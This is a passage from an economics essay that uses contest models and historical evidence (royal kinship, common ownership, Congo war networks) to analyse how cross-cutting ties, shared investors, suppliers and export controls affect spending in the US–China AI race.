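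March and Sahm's teams fit inside one larger contest, whereas cross-cutting membership requires two different ways of dividing the same players. Imagine four laboratories, two American and two Chinese. In each country, one publishes its model weights and the other does not. The first contest is between the countries, and victory is worth 100 to each laboratory on the winning side. A second contest, also worth 100 to each winner, could be between the countries again or between open and closed models, for example over which kind becomes the industry's standard. Each laboratory's spending counts in both. Total spending is:

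| | Both contests divide the laboratories by country | The second divides them into open and closed |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish laboratories | 100 | 100 |
| Laboratories fully loyal to all their partners | 200 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, an American laboratory that helps its country win also helps its compatriot and harms its Chinese partner from the other contest. It cares equally about the two laboratories, so these effects cancel out. This matches Coser's claim quite closely. Crossed loyalties prevent loyalty from adding to the fighting, although the laboratories still spend 100.

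### Kings, voters and rebels

Royal marriages offer a rare chance to test whether ties prevent wars. Rulers often chose marriages for political reasons, so comparing related and unrelated rulers would be misleading. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) instead studied what happened when a relative shared by two European monarchs died of a cause unconnected with politics, such as old age or illness. When such a death cut the last tie between two rulers whose children had married, the chance of war between their countries in a given year rose by 9.5 percentage points, according to *Family ties* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association. The share of European monarchs with kinship ties tripled between 1495 and 1918, and Benzell and Cooke attribute nearly half of the decline in war after 1800 to this increase.

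Affection between royal relatives need not be the reason, since they also carried messages, promoted trade and served as hostages or spies. Kinship did not prevent the First World War, in which Britain and Germany fought each other although George V and Wilhelm II were first cousins. By then both monarchs shared decisions about war with ministers and generals who had no relatives on the other side.

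Financial ties can change opinions even when the stake is small. Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2018) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100. Recipients could trade their assets for up to seven weeks. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect the questions with the assets. The assets raised the vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 25 per cent in the control group, and cut the vote for parties sceptical of talks by about as much.

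A wish to protect their investment does not explain the change, since participants who had sold everything before election day changed at least as much. Israeli and Palestinian assets also had similar effects. Jha and Shayo's evidence suggests that trading made people more aware of what the conflict cost the whole economy, and some of the effect lasted a year. In the model, these voters saw fighting as more costly but did not care more about the other side.

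Cross-cutting ties can also make a group harder to mobilise. Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, studied more than 100 countries and found that civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to begin where ethnic groups were mixed in class, region and religion. They argue that rebel leaders there find fewer people who identify with the cause, and have more trouble controlling and communicating with them. Such ties work by making each side less cohesive, even if there is no goodwill between the sides.

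### Allies and enemies in one war

The Second Congo War, which began in 1998, did not have two clear opposing camps. König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, followed 80 armed groups over 13 years and classified each pair as allies, enemies or neutral. In their version of the Tullock contest, a group's strength is its own effort, plus a fraction β of its allies' efforts, minus a fraction γ of its enemies'. They estimated β at about 0.08 and γ at about 0.11 by using rainfall in the home areas of allies and enemies, which affects how much those groups fight but does not directly affect how much anyone else does.

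If only two groups competed for a prize of 500, these estimates would imply total spending of 314 if they were enemies, 250 if they were neutral and 212 if they were allies. Allies in this model care only about themselves, but they spend less because part of each one's effort also strengthens the other, so spending more gives them a smaller advantage.

When König and colleagues simulated all the enemies becoming neutral, fighting fell by 65 per cent. Clashes between the Congolese army and Rwanda made up only 1 per cent of the violence, but ending their hostility in the simulation reduced the total by 6 per cent, because other groups then had less reason to fight. These are predictions from a fitted model, and the researchers assumed in most of them that no other relationship would change.

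### Owners with shares in both rivals

Economists use the term common ownership when the same investors own parts of competing companies. These investors have a reason to prefer a less intense contest, since they gain nothing when one of their companies takes a customer from another. If a single investor controlled a laboratory and ran it for the investor's own benefit, λ would be the investor's share of the rival divided by its share of the laboratory. If the investor owned 30 per cent of the laboratory and 10 per cent of the rival, λ would be one third.

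Evidence that common ownership softens competition is mixed. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but others reanalysed the data a few years later and found no such effect. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated the weights that large American companies would give to each other's profits if managers served all their shareholders' portfolios. The average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. A weight (λ) of 0.7 would cut conflict spending by 70 per cent.

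The asset managers Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest shareholders of Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft. Nobody knows what the four companies would spend on data centres if they didn't share these owners, but their managers have reasons to ignore the shared ownership. Much of the managers' pay is in their own company's shares, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the company's shareholder votes.

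AI companies' direct stakes in each other are larger but often come without control. According to court documents reported in 2025, Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no voting rights and no board seat. Google therefore cannot make Anthropic spend less, but its stake gives it a small reason to spend less itself. If the two were the only contenders for a prize of 500 and Google took full account of its stake, total spending would fall from 250 to 231.

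Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. At Anthropic's reported valuation of $350 billion, the full investment would amount to a stake of about 1.4 per cent. Even if OpenAI acted purely in Microsoft's interest, it would give Anthropic's profits only about 0.05 times as much weight as its own.

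### Suppliers who are paid by everyone

Microsoft also sells computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion worth and Anthropic $30 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it signed a $38 billion supply contract with OpenAI that November. Microsoft and Amazon have ties to both rivals, but they gain when the rivals compete harder.

Suppose a supplier owns 10 per cent of every laboratory and makes a profit of 30 cents on each dollar they spend with it. If the prize is fixed, each extra dollar the laboratories spend with the supplier costs it 10 cents as an owner and earns it 30 cents as a seller. Nvidia kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales in 2025 after paying the direct costs of its products, so it would have to own over 70 per cent of every laboratory before it lost money when they competed by buying more of its chips.

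A dominant supplier can unintentionally slow the race by raising its prices. As the example of lighter rules showed, equal contenders spend the same amount when the cost of effort changes. If their only chip maker doubles its price, they buy half as many chips and its revenue stays the same. Späth describes near-monopolies at every layer of AI supply, so this may be happening to some extent. At the higher price, more of the laboratories' spending is transferred to the supplier as profit, and only the resources that go into making chips are used up.

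### Ties inside a bloc and ties between blocs

Nearly all of these owners, sellers and buyers are American. The earlier example of four laboratories can show how much this matters. The laboratories compete separately for a market worth 100, and each also values its country's victory at P. Without ties, they spend 75 + P/2 in total. To add ties, we assume that each laboratory gives a weight of 0.2 to the payoff of one other, either its compatriot or a foreign partner.

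| Value of national victory, P | No ties | Ties to the compatriot | Ties to a foreign partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 125 | 130 | 110 |

A tie to either a domestic or a foreign laboratory reduces spending on the fight over the market by 5, because each laboratory wants to take fewer customers from its partner. In the national contest, however, a laboratory tied to a compatriot spends more to win because its partner gains too, whereas one with a foreign partner spends less because its partner would lose. Shared American investors may soften competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they give neither company a reason to compete less hard against DeepSeek.

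Investment that spans American and Chinese developers is rarer. In 2024, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company reportedly joined a funding round for the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, and a Saudi investment firm, Kingdom Holding, invested in Elon Musk's xAI. Small investors like these have a reason to want both sides to spend less on conflict, but no power to make them do so.

Researchers link the blocs more closely. The think tank MacroPolo studied the people who wrote leading AI papers presented in 2022. Among the best of them at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most researchers do not decide how much their employers spend. But those who can move to a winning rival have less to lose if their own side falls behind, and the methods they take with them make a lead harder to keep. Both effects lower spending in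 the model.

Published research and open-weight models also lower spending, even when nobody moves between sides, because one side's work strengthens the other, as with the leaks described earlier. If a fifth of each cohesive group's effort helped its rival, total spending would fall from 250 to 167. This reduction does not depend on goodwill, but a laboratory that dislikes helping its rivals can end it if it stops publishing.

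Most states deal with both the United States and China, and Späth argues that none of them can secure every layer of AI supply on its own, however much it spends. Buying from both sides gives such a state little influence over how hard they compete. It may even add to the prize, since the two are also competing for its market. In the Congo, König and colleagues found that fighting by neutral groups had no effect on the fighting efforts of the others. A state could do more if it controlled something both sides needed, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government has restricted what ASML may sell to China, which raises China's costs.

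### Cutting the ties

Governments have been removing links between the blocs for several years. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has barred some American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. Under a 2020 order, it also excludes Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to China's military programmes. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. China has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips and reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs in 2025 not to travel to the United States.

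Third parties have had to choose sides. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its investments in China and removed Chinese equipment as it sought closer ties with American suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Simmel described this process, in which a struggle makes it hard to keep belonging to both sides. Kruger (2019), in *Replicating and Extending Evidence for the Unilaterality of Group Loyalty*, offers an evolutionary reason: people loyal to several competing groups look like possible defectors, so others come to expect loyalty to only one. Critics had attributed some earlier experimental evidence for this norm to flawed methods.

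Suspicion of divided loyalty is sometimes justified, since employees do take secrets with them when they leave. But people with ties to both sides also have the most reason to want a settlement, so a rule that removes all of them removes likely supporters of a settlement along with people who might leak secrets.

The model can show what happens when one side cuts ties to gain an advantage. Suppose two cohesive groups, A and B, begin with equal costs and a λ of 0.2. A imposes the export controls described earlier, which double B's cost per unit of effort, and the hostility reduces λ to zero on both sides. B then retaliates by doubling A's costs, for example by withholding minerals that A's factories need.

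| | A's chance of winning | Money spent | Units of effort | A's net payoff | B's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in place | 50% | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| A imposes controls | 67% | 222 | 167 | 222 | 56 |
| B retaliates | 50% | 250 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

Controls work well for A as long as B cannot retaliate. If B does, the odds are even again, and both groups are worse off than at the start. In 2025, for example, China restricted exports of rare earths, which chip and magnet makers need. The starting λ of 0.2 is probably too high for AI, and with a smaller λ the controls would destroy less goodwill.

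The effort column complicates the case against controls. If effort makes a catastrophe more likely, the fall from 200 units to 125 also makes the race safer, though at a high price. A common speed limit would achieve the same reduction without the expense.

Controls aimed at one contender can lead others to do more. When König and colleagues simulated an arms embargo that made fighting ten times as expensive for a single Congolese group, that group usually fought 40 to 60 per cent less. The other groups fought more in response, so even the most effective embargo cut total fighting by only 3 per cent, and some increased it. This is less likely in a contest between two large blocs, because nobody else is ready to take the weaker side's place. It matters more for controls on a single company, whose domestic competitors can take over its customers and staff.

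Limits on foreign researchers can hurt the country that imposes them. An embargo on chips raises the rival's costs, but a researcher who has to leave may go home and work for the rival. If the departures raised country A's cost per unit of effort by 10 per cent and lowered rival B's by 10 per cent, A's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 per cent and total spending would hardly change. The effect would be smaller if most of those who left stopped working on AI, or if B had been gaining more from knowledge leaked through them than A gained from their work.
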